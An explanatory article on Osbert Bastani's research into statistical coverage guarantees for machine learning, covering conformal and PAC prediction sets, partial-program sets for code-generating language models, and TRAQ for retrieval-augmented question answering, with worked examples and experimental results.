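# Osbert Bastani on uncertainty guarantees for large language models

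## What a prediction-set guarantee says

Osbert Bastani, an associate professor in the Department of Computer and Information Science at the University of Pennsylvania, works on statistical guarantees for machine learning. He leads trustML@Penn, a group that studies trustworthy machine learning and its links with programming languages. Much modern software mixes ordinary code with learned components such as neural networks, and Bastani's *Research Statement* assumes that those components will sometimes err. For example, nobody can promise that a neural network will detect every obstacle in front of a robot. He aims to measure how uncertain each component is, attach a probabilistic guarantee to the measurement, and combine these guarantees into one for the whole system. The abstract of his talk "Towards Verifiable Machine Learning", published by PRECISE (2022), a research center at Penn, refers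 to "provable correctness guarantees" for any given model.

He and his co-authors later extended this work to language models that write code and to models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Both applications use prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers that a system outputs instead of a single answer. The guarantee concerns how often the set contains the right answer.

### Why a model's own confidence is not enough

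Most models already produce something that looks like a measure of uncertainty, such as the probability an image classifier assigns to each label or the confidence a language model gives when prompted. But these numbers need not match how often the model is right. Deep networks tend to overfit their training data, which makes them overconfident. Park, Bastani, Matni and Lee (2020) point out in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* that the networks' confidence is unreliable even on new data from the same source as the training data.

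In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88%, and the models were right 79% of the time. The gap varied with difficulty, so subtracting nine points from every confidence score would not correct it. The models were mostly underconfident on science trivia. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%.

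The problem persists in much stronger models, at least on hard questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its mean estimate for the 87 conjectures that survived an audit was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Part of this gap is due to the design, because a list restricted to high estimates tends to collect overestimates. The estimates were bad probabilities but ranked the problems fairly well, since a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. Prediction sets suit this situation because they use a model's scores only to rank candidates and take the error rate from data.

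Another approach is to adjust the probabilities themselves. Temperature scaling, which Park and colleagues use as a preliminary step, fits a single number on held-out data that sharpens or flattens all of a network's probabilities together. This helps, but the adjusted probabilities still come with no guarantee. Bastani also prefers sets because a guarantee about the set often translates directly into a safety guarantee for the system, and because existing software can use sets more easily. A conventional robot planner, for example, can steer around a set of possible obstacles but would have to be changed to plan with probabilities.

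### From scores to sets

The construction starts with a scoring function f(x, y), which is any rule that rates how well an answer y fits an input x. Higher scores mean a better fit, and the model's own probability will do. The user then fixes a threshold τ and keeps every answer that reaches it:

C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ τ }

A high threshold gives small sets that often miss the right answer. Lowering it can only add answers, so the sets grow and the misses become rarer. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct answer. The task is to bring coverage up to 1 − ε without making the sets larger than necessary, where the error level ε is the share of misses the user will tolerate.

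The user sets τ with a calibration set, which is a collection of n examples with known answers that the model did not see in training. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) suggest using about 500 examples. For each example, the user computes the score of the correct answer, then sorts the n scores from lowest to highest. An example is a miss when its correct answer scores below τ, so to permit k misses, the user sets τ equal to the score in position k + 1. The right choice of k depends on which guarantee the user wants.

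### Two guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in the late 1990s, turns any model's scores into sets with this property:

P[ y ∈ C(x) ] ≥ 1 − ε

If the n calibration cases and the new case all come from the same source, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest k + 1 places, which happens with probability (k + 1)/(n + 1). So k can be any number that keeps this fraction at or below ε. Angelopoulos and Bates express this condition as a requirement that at least ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ of the calibration scores reach the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.

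This is the marginal guarantee. Its probability is an average over the new input, its correct answer and the calibration set, as Colombo (2026) explains in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*. But a user calibrates only once, with one calibration set. If that set is unrepresentative, coverage may stay below 1 − ε for as long as the system runs, because the guarantee can still hold on average if other calibration sets give higher coverage. Li, Park, Lee and Bastani (2023) also note this weakness in *TRAQ*.

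The PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") keeps the two sources of chance apart. With Z for the calibration set:

P_Z[ P_xy[ y ∈ C(x) ] ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is the coverage this particular user will get on new cases, with the calibration set held fixed. The outer probability is taken over the calibration sets the user might have drawn. Together they guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, coverage on new cases is at least 1 − ε. The user chooses both δ and ε, but cannot tell afterwards whether the calibration set they drew gives coverage below 1 − ε.

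Neither guarantee applies to a single input. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women. He also proves that a guarantee for each input is useless when inputs hardly ever repeat exactly. To guarantee coverage of 1 − ε for each input, whatever the source of the data, a method would have to include each possible label, right or wrong, in the set with probability at least 1 − ε. Colombo shows that the marginal guarantee implies little about individual inputs. For ε = 0.1, at least half of all inputs must have coverage of 80% or better, but if the bound has to hold for nine inputs in ten, it drops to zero.

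The PAC version also comes from Vovk, who proved it in the same 2012 paper and showed that it follows from classical results on tolerance regions, a statistical tool for enclosing a chosen share of a population. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be shown, with some work, to be equivalent to his. They added an efficient algorithm, a link to learning theory and a demonstration on modern networks. In his research statement, Bastani describes the work as the first application of conformal prediction to deep neural networks such as ResNet, an image classifier.

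### A worked example

Suppose a user has 100 calibration cases and will tolerate misses in one case out of ten, so n = 100 and ε = 0.1. The marginal rule allows k = 9 misses, since (9 + 1)/101 is about 0.099, but not k = 10, which gives 0.109. The user therefore sets τ at the tenth-lowest score.

For the PAC guarantee, let δ = 0.05 and consider the threshold t at which the true miss rate is exactly 10%. Each calibration case misses at t with probability 0.1, independently of the others, so the number of misses there follows the binomial distribution. Calibration fails only if the user ends up with a threshold above t. But a higher threshold misses everything that t misses and possibly more. If the chosen threshold has at most k misses, then t has at most k as well, and the chance of that is the binomial sum on the left:

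Σ (i = 0 to k) (n choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ < δ

Park and colleagues take the largest k that satisfies this inequality. Here the sum is about 0.024 for k = 4 and about 0.058 for k = 5, so the user may permit 4 misses. The table gives the exact figures when no two scores tie.

| Misses permitted in 100 | Chance that true coverage is below 90% | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 96.0% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 95.0% |
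| 5 | 5.8% | 94.1% |
| 9 | 45.1% | 90.1% |

The last row shows the marginal rule. Its coverage averages the target 90%, but nearly half of all users would get less than that, though usually not by much. The PAC rule cuts that risk to one in forty, but it requires a lower threshold and larger sets, and its coverage averages 95%. The difference narrows with more data. With 1,000 calibration cases, the PAC rule permits misses in a little over 8% of them.

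The guarantee also requires a minimum number of calibration cases. With k = 0, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that t has no misses. For ε = 0.1, this is 0.052 with 28 cases and 0.047 with 29, so below 29 cases even a calibration set without a miss is too little evidence for the guarantee. Vovk also offers a simpler formula, but it needs more than −ln δ/(2ε²) cases, or about 150 here, so the exact calculation is worth the extra work.

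Park and colleagues calibrated ResNet on 20,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001. A general-purpose bound from learning theory was useless at these settings because it subtracts a safety margin of about 3.5 percentage points from a tolerance of 1 point. The binomial rule produced valid sets. They were substantially larger for pictures that ResNet labelled wrongly than for those it labelled correctly, which is what a user would want from a measure of uncertainty.

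### Why a bad model gives large sets

Both arguments work for any scoring function, even a poor one, provided that nobody tuned it on the calibration cases. The marginal argument uses only the ranks of the scores, and the PAC argument uses only a count of misses.

Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise. The correct answer then scores no better than the wrong ones, so the threshold has to fall until it admits about 90% of all answers. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, each set would hold about 900 of them. Coverage would be 90%, but the sets would be useless. The guarantee alone is therefore weak evidence that a system is any good, and a reader who sees "90% coverage" also needs to know how large the sets are.

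Better scores produce smaller sets, so Park and colleagues use temperature scaling, even though it never changes the order of the answers to any one input. The same threshold applies to every input, so comparisons between inputs matter too. In their example, a network gives three labels probabilities of 1/3 each for one picture, and 3/4, 1/4 and 0 for another. Any threshold low enough to admit the second label of the second picture (1/4) also admits all three labels of the first. After flattening, the second picture's probabilities come close to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and a threshold of 2/5 admits its first two labels and none from the first picture. On ImageNet, scaling noticeably reduced the size of the largest sets.

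Both arguments require new cases to resemble the calibration cases. The standard assumption is that the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that calibration and new cases come separately from one unchanging source. In the PAC argument, the count of misses is binomial because the cases are independent and the miss rate is constant. The marginal argument requires only exchangeability, the slightly weaker assumption that shuffling the cases would not change their joint probability. Bastani acknowledges that these methods "rely heavily" on such assumptions and that the assumptions often fail in practice, for instance when a hospital with different patients adopts the model.

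### Too many answers to list

So far the user has been able to score every candidate answer and read the ones that pass, which is easy with 1,000 labels. But a language model outputs a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. In *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023) observe that a set containing only a small fraction of these sequences can still be exponentially large. Such a set could satisfy the guarantee but be too large for a programmer to read.

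Ordinary language adds a further complication, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. For example, "deep learning is a branch of machine learning" and "machine learning includes deep learning" mean the same thing. Li and colleagues give a similar example and note that a model may divide its probability among such wordings, so that each has a low probability even when their combined probability is high. They therefore build sets of meanings instead of wordings. For code, Khakhar and colleagues allow only sets that a single program with holes in it can represent.

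## Prediction sets for generated code

A code model may be uncertain about one line and still get the rest of the program right. A single probability for the whole program hides this. According to *Lecture 12* (2024), slides from a University of Pennsylvania course on trustworthy machine learning, that probability also shrinks quickly as the output gets more complex, and the probabilities of different parts can be highly correlated. A list of alternative programs is little better, because the reader has to compare them to find the differences. Khakhar and colleagues instead show the programmer one program and leave its uncertain parts blank. They describe their 2023 paper as the first to construct PAC prediction sets for models that generate code.

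### Programs with holes

A partial program is a program with some of its code replaced by holes, written ??. It represents the set of all programs that result from filling the holes, and this set can be infinite even when the text is short.

Each hole replaces a subtree of the program's syntax tree, which shows how the program is built from nested units of code. A subtree is one node and everything below it. For the program `print([1,2,3])`, the programmer might see `print([??])` or `print(??)`, but not `print([??)`, which is hard to read because the brackets don't match. Khakhar and colleagues also limit the number of holes to m, typically between one and three. Without a limit, the method could output `print([??,??,??])`, which is more complicated than `print([??])` and hardly more informative.

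Their main example is a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The correct query joins three tables (countries, car makers and car models) in order to count models from the United States. PICARD, a model that translates questions into SQL, left out the table of models, so its query counts makers instead. With m = 2, the method turns PICARD's query into this:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM countries AS t1
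JOIN ?? on ?? WHERE t1.countryname = "usa"
```

Only one JOIN remains, while the correct query has two. But a hole accepts any sequence of tokens, so the second hole can hold the first join's condition followed by the entire missing join. So the set contains the correct query even though PICARD's answer was wrong.

### Deciding what to remove

The method starts from the model's best single program. Each leaf v of the syntax tree (a node with nothing below it) gets an uncertainty based on the probability p(v) that the model gave to that piece of code:

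ℓ(v) = −log p(v)

A leaf with probability 1 has an uncertainty of 0, and a leaf with probability 0.37 has an uncertainty of about 1. The program's uncertainty is the sum over all its leaves. Strictly, p(v) should depend only on the units of code that enclose v, but a language model predicts each token from the text before it. Khakhar and colleagues use the model's probabilities as a rough substitute. This can make the holes larger than necessary, but it does not affect the guarantee.

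A hole contributes zero uncertainty, because it accepts any code and so has probability 1. (The paper gives the uncertainty itself as 1 at one point, but this is a slip.) The method can therefore reduce the total by replacing uncertain code with holes. It removes as few nodes as possible while keeping the uncertainty of the remaining code at or below a cap τ:

Σ (remaining leaves v) ℓ(v) ≤ τ

Finding the best solution is an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables take only whole values. Each node has two yes-or-no variables, one for whether a hole starts there and one for whether the node is removed. The constraints allow at most m holes and remove a node exactly when a hole starts at that node or above it. A lower cap forces more code out, so lowering τ enlarges the set, as it does for ordinary prediction sets.

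A monotonicity constraint also requires any node removed at one cap to be removed at every lower cap, so that the partial programs are nested. The integer program therefore covers a series of caps at once and minimizes the total number of nodes removed across them. Nesting matters because PAC calibration assumes that a stricter threshold misses everything a looser one misses. Khakhar and colleagues prove that any nested series of partial programs corresponds to some scoring function with ordinary thresholds, so the existing guarantee applies without anyone having to compute that function.

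The method then uses the calibration examples to choose the cap. For each cap, it counts a miss on every example where any piece of the retained code is absent from the known correct program. It selects the highest cap with at most k misses, where k comes from the same binomial calculation as before.

### A small tree with invented numbers

Suppose a model writes `return round(price * rate, digits)`. The syntax tree has seven nodes: the return statement, the function call inside it, the three parts of the call (`round`, the product and `digits`), and the two parts of the product (`price` and `rate`). Let the uncertainties be 0.2 for `round`, 0.6 each for `price` and `rate`, and 1.0 for `digits`, which makes 2.4 in total. With one hole allowed and four caps to cover, the integer program gives these results:

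| Cap τ | Partial program | Nodes removed | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | `return round(price * rate, digits)` | 0 | 2.4 |
| 1.4 | `return round(??, digits)` | 3 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | `return round(??, digits)` | 3 | 1.2 |
| 0 | `return ??` | 6 | 0 |

In the second row, a user with a cap of 1.4 loses three nodes instead of one because of monotonicity. Removing `digits` alone would bring the uncertainty down to exactly 1.4. But at a cap of 1.2 the smallest sufficient hole is the product, which does not contain `digits`, so the two solutions would not be nested. The integer program can remove the product at both caps, for a total of six nodes, or remove `digits` at 1.4 and the whole call at 1.2, for a total of seven. The solution is the first option because it removes fewer nodes.

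Suppose the user has 100 calibration tasks, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. These settings permit four misses. If the four caps, from highest to lowest, produced 30, 9, 4 and 1 misses, the user would choose the cap of 1.2. That cap then applies to every new task. A program with a total uncertainty below 1.2 is shown in full, and a less certain one gets a hole.

### Results on SQL and Python

Khakhar and colleagues tested the method on two models from 2021, both far weaker than current ones. They ran PICARD on 7,000 examples from Spider, a collection of questions about many databases, each paired with a matching SQL query. For Python, they ran Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on problems from two standard collections, APPS and HumanEval. They gave Codex each problem and some lines of the reference solution, and it had to write the rest.

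They set δ = 0.01 and compared the integer program with a greedy baseline. The baseline also builds nested partial programs, but it picks each removal separately, always taking the one that reduces uncertainty most per node. The figures below are approximate.

| | SQL (PICARD) | Python (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single answer correct | 70% | 74% |
| Nodes removed at ε = 0.15 | 45% | 55% |
| Nodes removed by the greedy baseline | 55% | 65% |

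Coverage exceeded the target in every setting, and the integer program consistently kept more code than the baseline. But for SQL, going from 70% correct answers to at least 85% coverage meant removing nearly half of the code. Khakhar and colleagues attribute the removals largely to errors in the underlying models. Listing several complete programs would not have solved the problem either, because adding the models' next-best answers raised coverage only slightly.

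One hole was usually enough, and allowing more made little difference. Khakhar and colleagues suggest that most errors are confined to one place, though they say this needs more analysis. Another possible explanation is that a hole removing half of a program can cover several errors in different places.

They also acknowledge that the user has to choose an error level, that the method depends heavily on a good underlying model, and that partial programs are only one way to represent a set of programs. Comparing the alternatives would require user studies, which they did not run, so it is unclear whether a programmer is better off with a query missing half its code or a complete query that is wrong 30% of the time.

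### What counts as correct

In these experiments, only the dataset's reference program counts as correct. Suppose the reference computes an average with `return sum(xs) / len(xs)` and the model writes `return mean(xs)`. Both work, but the model's version counts as a miss unless the hole covers everything after `return`. Even a different variable name can cause a miss. Calibration therefore counts too many misses and sets the cap too low, which removes working code.

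This error goes in only one direction. If the reference program is right, a hit means the retained code belongs to at least one correct program. But a hit may provide very little information, because replacing the whole program with a single hole covers every reference, which gives 100% coverage.

Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, provide evidence of how much the definition of correctness matters. Their system either shows one complete program or abstains, and it limits the share of shown programs that are wrong. It could show less than 1% of GPT-4o's answers on each of four Python datasets when a program had to match the reference, but 34% on APPS when automatically generated tests determined correctness. The test-based standard was lenient, since a program needed an expected pass rate of only 65% and up to 30% of the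 shown programs could fall short of that. Codex's 74% against a single reference is surprisingly high by comparison, probably because Codex had already seen part of the reference solution.

### Calibration without nesting

Two lines of later work address the weaknesses of the 2023 method. The first concerns its monotonicity requirement, which can require removing code only to keep the sets nested. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024) calibrates without this requirement.

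If the sets are not nested, it is risky to try many settings and pick the one with the smallest sets among those that pass, because each additional setting is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix the order of the tests in advance, from the largest sets to the smallest. They apply the binomial test to each setting in turn, stop at the first failure and keep the last setting that passed. This procedure can select a setting that misses more than ε of new cases only if the earliest such setting in the order passes. The chance that this setting has k misses or fewer, and so passes, is below δ, regardless of how many settings come after it or whether their sets are nested. The approach adapts learn-then-test, an earlier framework for controlling error rates when monotonicity fails.

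Zhang and colleagues applied their method to several kinds of output, including years. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, questions whose answers lay between 1970 and 2020. For "When was 7 Lincoln Square completed?", whose answer is 1979, standard conformal prediction gave six scattered years: 1979, 1997, 2007, 2016, 2017 and 2019. The new method instead outputs at most m intervals.

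| Intervals allowed | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1979–2019 | 1979–2019 | 1987–2020 |
| 4 | 1979–1980, 1997, 2007, 2015–2019 | 1979, 1997, 2007, 2015–2019 | 1997, 2015–2017, 2019 |

The sets in the first row are not nested, which monotonicity would have ruled out. The interval for ε = 0.2 is shorter than the others but includes 2020, which they do not. Both sets for ε = 0.2 also miss the correct year, as the guarantee allows in up to one case in five. The intervals are wide partly because the model answered only about a third of the questions correctly.

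The new method gave smaller sets than a baseline adapted from the 2023 paper in almost every setting, and the difference was largest with two or four intervals. Zhang and colleagues also tested it with GPT-4o mini on MBPP, a collection of beginner-level Python problems, and reported similar trends. But they still compared each partial program with a single reference, so a working program written differently could count as a miss.

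Another option is to keep monotonicity but make the prediction sets smaller. *Compact Conformal Subgraphs* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) does this for route planning, where the prediction set is a small part of a road network that should contain the driver's actual route. The smallest suitable networks for different coverage levels are not always nested, so Gollapudi and colleagues use an approximate algorithm whose networks are. They prove limits on how far its solutions can fall short of the best ones, but they did not test the method on code.

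### Accepting any program that passes the tests

In the second line of work, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduced RisCoSet, which drops both monotonicity and the requirement to match a single reference program. For each calibration task, the model writes 20 additional programs, and RisCoSet keeps those that pass the task's tests. A partial program counts as a hit if it covers at least one known correct program. The extra programs are needed only during calibration, so they do not slow the system down on new tasks.

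Xu and colleagues tested RisCoSet with three open-weight models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. They set δ = 0.1, a weaker requirement than the 0.01 used in the 2023 experiments. At ε = 0.15, RisCoSet removed 24.5% fewer nodes on MBPP and 20.3% fewer on APPS than the better of its two baselines. Most of the benefit from sampling came from the first five extra programs.

Xu and colleagues compared RisCoSet with the 2023 method and a greedy variant of it, but not with the method of Zhang and colleagues, which had already removed monotonicity. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain came from dropping monotonicity and how much from accepting more programs. Xu and colleagues believe they were the first to apply learn-then-test to structured code generation, although Zhang and colleagues had already used a version of it on MBPP.

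Even with both changes, the sets can be very large. At ε = 0.1 on MBPP, RisCoSet removed about 82% of the nodes, which leaves the programmer with little more than an outline. Allowing two or more holes gave worse results. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model's probabilities are unreliable, several smaller holes may be in the wrong places and leave errors uncovered.

RisCoSet also requires extra computation to run the tests. To reduce it, Xu and colleagues offer an option that accepts the programs the model is most confident about without running them. If the user lets up to 10% of the sampled programs be wrongly counted as correct, this option avoids 29% of the test runs on MBPP but lowers the coverage target from 90% to 81%. The proof for this option assumes that each correct program has the same chance of being in the set, independently of the others. This is doubtful, since correct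 programs for one task often share code.

RisCoSet reduces the problem of multiple correct answers but does not remove it. A working program still counts as a miss if the partial program covers neither it nor any of the sampled solutions. RisCoSet also introduces the opposite error, because a wrong program can pass every test. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' scores dropped when the test suites grew. A hit therefore means that the retained code belongs to a program that passed the available tests.

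## TRAQ: prediction sets for answers drawn from documents

Language models sometimes hallucinate, answering factual questions with confident statements that are false or made up. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces this problem by finding relevant passages in a collection such as Wikipedia and having the model answer from them. But the search may return the wrong passage, or the model may answer incorrectly even when given the right one.

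TRAQ (Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Question Answering) builds prediction sets for both retrieval and answering. It keeps enough passages to include the right one at a chosen rate, collects a set of answers from each passage, and outputs all the answers together. Li and colleagues describe this as the first statistical guarantee of correctness for retrieval-augmented generation as a whole.

### Adding two error budgets

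In the first step, TRAQ uses a retriever that turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. Each calibration question comes with a passage marked as the most relevant. The scores of these marked passages determine a threshold, just as the scores of correct labels did for images. For a new question, TRAQ takes the 20 highest-scoring passages and keeps those that reach the threshold.

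The second step works the same way, except that the threshold applies to answers. TRAQ sets this threshold using the answers the model gives when it has the right passage.

Each step has its own error level, and the two must add up to the overall ε. Suppose a user wants 90% coverage and splits the 10% error into 4% for missed passages and 6% for missed answers. With 300 calibration questions, the marginal rule then permits 11 misses in the first step and 17 in the second.

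The final set can miss the right answer only if at least one of two things happens:

- A: the right passage is not among the passages that TRAQ keeps.
- B: the right answer is not in the answer set for the right passage.

If neither happens, TRAQ keeps the right passage, and the answer set for that passage contains the right answer. The final set includes everything in that answer set, so it contains the right answer too. Therefore:

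P[final set misses] ≤ P[A] + P[B] ≤ 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10

This is a union bound, and it holds even if the two kinds of failure tend to occur together. It is also only slightly conservative. If the failures were independent, both steps would succeed in 0.96 × 0.94 = 90.2% of cases, compared with the guaranteed 90%. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) measured the gap in a related system that looks for evidence both for and against a claim. The union bound guaranteed that the system would find both in at least 90% of cases, and the system found both for 92.1% of 1,196 claims.

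The proof doesn't rely on the answer sets for the other passages, which can only add answers to the list. Most of these additions are wrong, but sometimes one is the right answer that would otherwise be missing.

The PAC version also divides δ between the steps. With δ = 0.1, each step gets 0.05, and the permitted misses in the example drop from 11 to 6 and from 17 to 11.

### Confidence from repeated answers

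To score answers, TRAQ samples 30 responses from the model to the same question and passage. It then sorts them into semantic clusters, which are groups of answers judged to mean the same thing. Two responses share a cluster if their ROUGE score, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1, is above 0.7. TRAQ can instead use a second language model to check whether each response implies the other. The confidence in an answer is its cluster's share of the 30 responses.

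For example, suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Canberra 21 times (in various wordings), Sydney six times, Melbourne twice and Perth once. The scores are 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, so a threshold of 0.1 keeps Canberra and Sydney.

Clustering combines the probability that a model splits among different wordings of the same answer. It requires only the model's text, which mattered for GPT-3.5 because OpenAI did not give users access to the model's probabilities. Cluster shares are a rough substitute for those probabilities, but this imprecision affects only the size of the sets.

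Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) took a different approach at about the same time in *Conformal Language Modeling*. Their method draws responses one by one, discards those that are poor or too similar to earlier ones, and stops when confidence in the set is high enough. In their simplified example, every response has the same probability p of being right. Keeping the chance of no right response to at most ε then takes log ε / log(1 − p) responses, rounded up, which gives seven for p = 0.3 and ε = 0.1. In practice p is unknown and differs between questions, so they use calibration data to choose the thresholds for discarding and stopping. Their PAC guarantee covers the model's answers but not the search for passages.

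Li and colleagues object that this approach needs the model's probabilities, which is true of its better versions. A simple version that only counts responses doesn't need them, but its sets were more than twice as large on average on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. However, the method of Quach and colleagues takes much less computation than TRAQ. They limited it to 20 responses per question, while TRAQ typically uses about 15 passages and therefore about 450 responses.

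### Choosing the split on separate data

The guarantee holds however the error budget is divided, but the division affects the size of the sets. If the user allots more of the budget to missed passages, TRAQ keeps fewer passages and combines fewer answer sets. But this leaves less of the budget for the answers, so the answer threshold drops and each passage contributes more clusters.

TRAQ looks for a good division with Bayesian optimization, a search method for problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computation and no formula gives the best solution. It tries one division on a separate set of questions, the optimization set, and records the average size of the final sets. It then fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts the average size for untried divisions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It uses these predictions to choose the next division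 to try. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the division with the smallest average size and computes new thresholds on the calibration set.

The proof remains valid because the search uses separate data. The calibration questions don't affect the chosen division, so it is as if the user had fixed it in advance. The guarantee still holds if the search is unsuccessful, though the sets can be larger.

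### Results with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2

Li and colleagues tested TRAQ in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model. They used three general question datasets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD) and one biomedical dataset, BioASQ. They took 1,000 questions from each, using 300 for calibration, 300 for optimization and 400 for testing.

Each step came close to its target coverage. The final sets usually exceeded their target. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model sometimes answering correctly without a relevant passage. The table shows the average number of clusters in the final set at 90% coverage.

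| Model and questions | Marginal | Marginal, no optimization | PAC | PAC, no optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, BioASQ | 8.9 | 10.3 | 16.3 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 10.3 | 12.2 | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 5.9 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| GPT-3.5, SQuAD | 12.6 | 14.1 | 21.3 | 25.9 |
| Llama-2, Natural Questions | 14.2 | 15.6 | 21.5 | 25.0 |
| Llama-2, TriviaQA | 117.9 | 122.6 | 145.2 | 157.2 |
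| Llama-2, SQuAD | 15.1 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.7 |

Optimization shrank the sets by 16.2% on average at the 80% and 90% coverage levels. It shrank the PAC sets more than the marginal ones, and it made little difference at lower coverage levels.

The sets for Llama-2 on TriviaQA are too large to use. They held 15.1 clusters on average at 80% coverage, and raising coverage to 90% made them nearly eight times as large. Li and colleagues found that the scores of the correct answers varied widely on these questions, which lowered the threshold. When a correct answer appears only once or twice in 30 responses, a threshold low enough to include it also includes almost every other answer. The average set size also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 51.

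One example in the TRAQ paper is the question of who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland. James Mason is a correct answer. Ordinary RAG gave Gary Busey, Judy Garland and Barbra Streisand, all wrong. TRAQ gave five names: Judy Garland, James Mason, Lady Gaga, Sid Luft and Danny Kaye. Without optimization, it gave seven. Busey, Streisand and Lady Gaga appeared in later remakes, so those names probably came from a mix-up between the films. TRAQ's set contains the right answer, but a user who doesn't know the film still has to work out which of the five names is correct.

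### Which questions the guarantee covers

Besides i.i.d. data, TRAQ assumes that the right passage is among the top 20 and that the model gives a right answer at least once in its 30 responses to that passage. If either assumption fails, TRAQ loses its main way of finding the right answer, and changing the threshold can't restore it. Jenkins and Cardei make the same point about their own system, writing that if the search misses all the relevant evidence, "no calibration procedure can recover the missing evidence".

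Li and colleagues state both assumptions, but they selected their 1,000 questions from each collection to satisfy them. The experiments therefore show that TRAQ works when the assumptions hold, but they don't measure how often that happens.

For BioASQ, the paper's appendix reports that the retriever found a relevant passage in its top 20 for only 75.7% of the test questions. The guarantee does not apply to the other 24.3%, so 90% coverage on the qualifying questions guarantees at most 0.9 × 75.7%, or about 68%, coverage over all questions. The guaranteed figure is lower if the model cannot answer some questions even with the right passage. Actual coverage may be higher, because models sometimes answer correctly without a relevant passage.

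A user could instead calibrate on all questions and count every failed search as a miss. On BioASQ, about a quarter of the questions would then be misses in the first step at any threshold, and calibration would show that the 90% guarantee cannot be met. Quach and colleagues take this approach, and their method reports when no setting passes the test on the calibration data.

The second assumption can also fail often. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) drew 50 responses per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, without giving it any documents. The reference answer was among the responses for 81% of TriviaQA questions, 53% of PopQA questions and 37% of SimpleQA questions. Coverage on each collection equaled this share, below the 90% target. The larger Qwen3-32B raised the share only from 61% to 66% across six collections.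 Retrieved passages would probably help, so these figures are not estimates for TRAQ, but they show that 50 responses often don't include the reference answer when a model lacks the knowledge.

Li and colleagues suggest retrieving more than 20 passages to make the first assumption more likely to hold. But each additional passage TRAQ keeps requires another 30 responses and may add wrong answers to the set.

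### Adding "I do not know"

For questions that the model cannot answer even with the right passage, Li and colleagues propose adding "I do not know" to the set. They collected about 10,000 questions with their most relevant passages and recorded whether GPT-3.5 could answer each question. They trained a classifier on two thirds of these to predict whether the model would succeed, and it was right for 95% of the test questions.

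They then calibrate the classifier using only questions that the model fails to answer. The threshold is low enough that at least 1 − ε of such questions get "I do not know" in their sets. For questions that the model can answer, the original guarantee applies. Each group has coverage of at least 1 − ε, so the two together do as well, provided that "I do not know" counts as the correct answer to a question the model cannot answer. (The printed proof has one inequality sign the wrong way round, but the result is correct.)

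The 95% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions the model could answer. If it could answer 95% of them, a classifier that always predicted success would be just as accurate. The guarantee holds regardless of the classifier's accuracy, but it is less useful with a poor classifier, because "I do not know" would have to be added to the prediction sets for many questions that the model can answer.

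The larger problem is that "I do not know" is added to the other answers instead of replacing them. A set with five wrong names and "I do not know" counts as a success if the model cannot answer the question. The user sees six options and cannot tell whether one of the names is right. The classifier also reads the question together with its most relevant passage, but in real use nobody has marked that passage. The extension does not help when the search fails, so the first assumption is still needed.

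### What "semantically correct" means in the tests

Li and colleagues say TRAQ's sets contain a "semantically correct" answer, but in their experiments they counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-1 score against the reference was above 0.3. ROUGE-1 measures how many individual words two texts share, not whether the texts mean the same thing.

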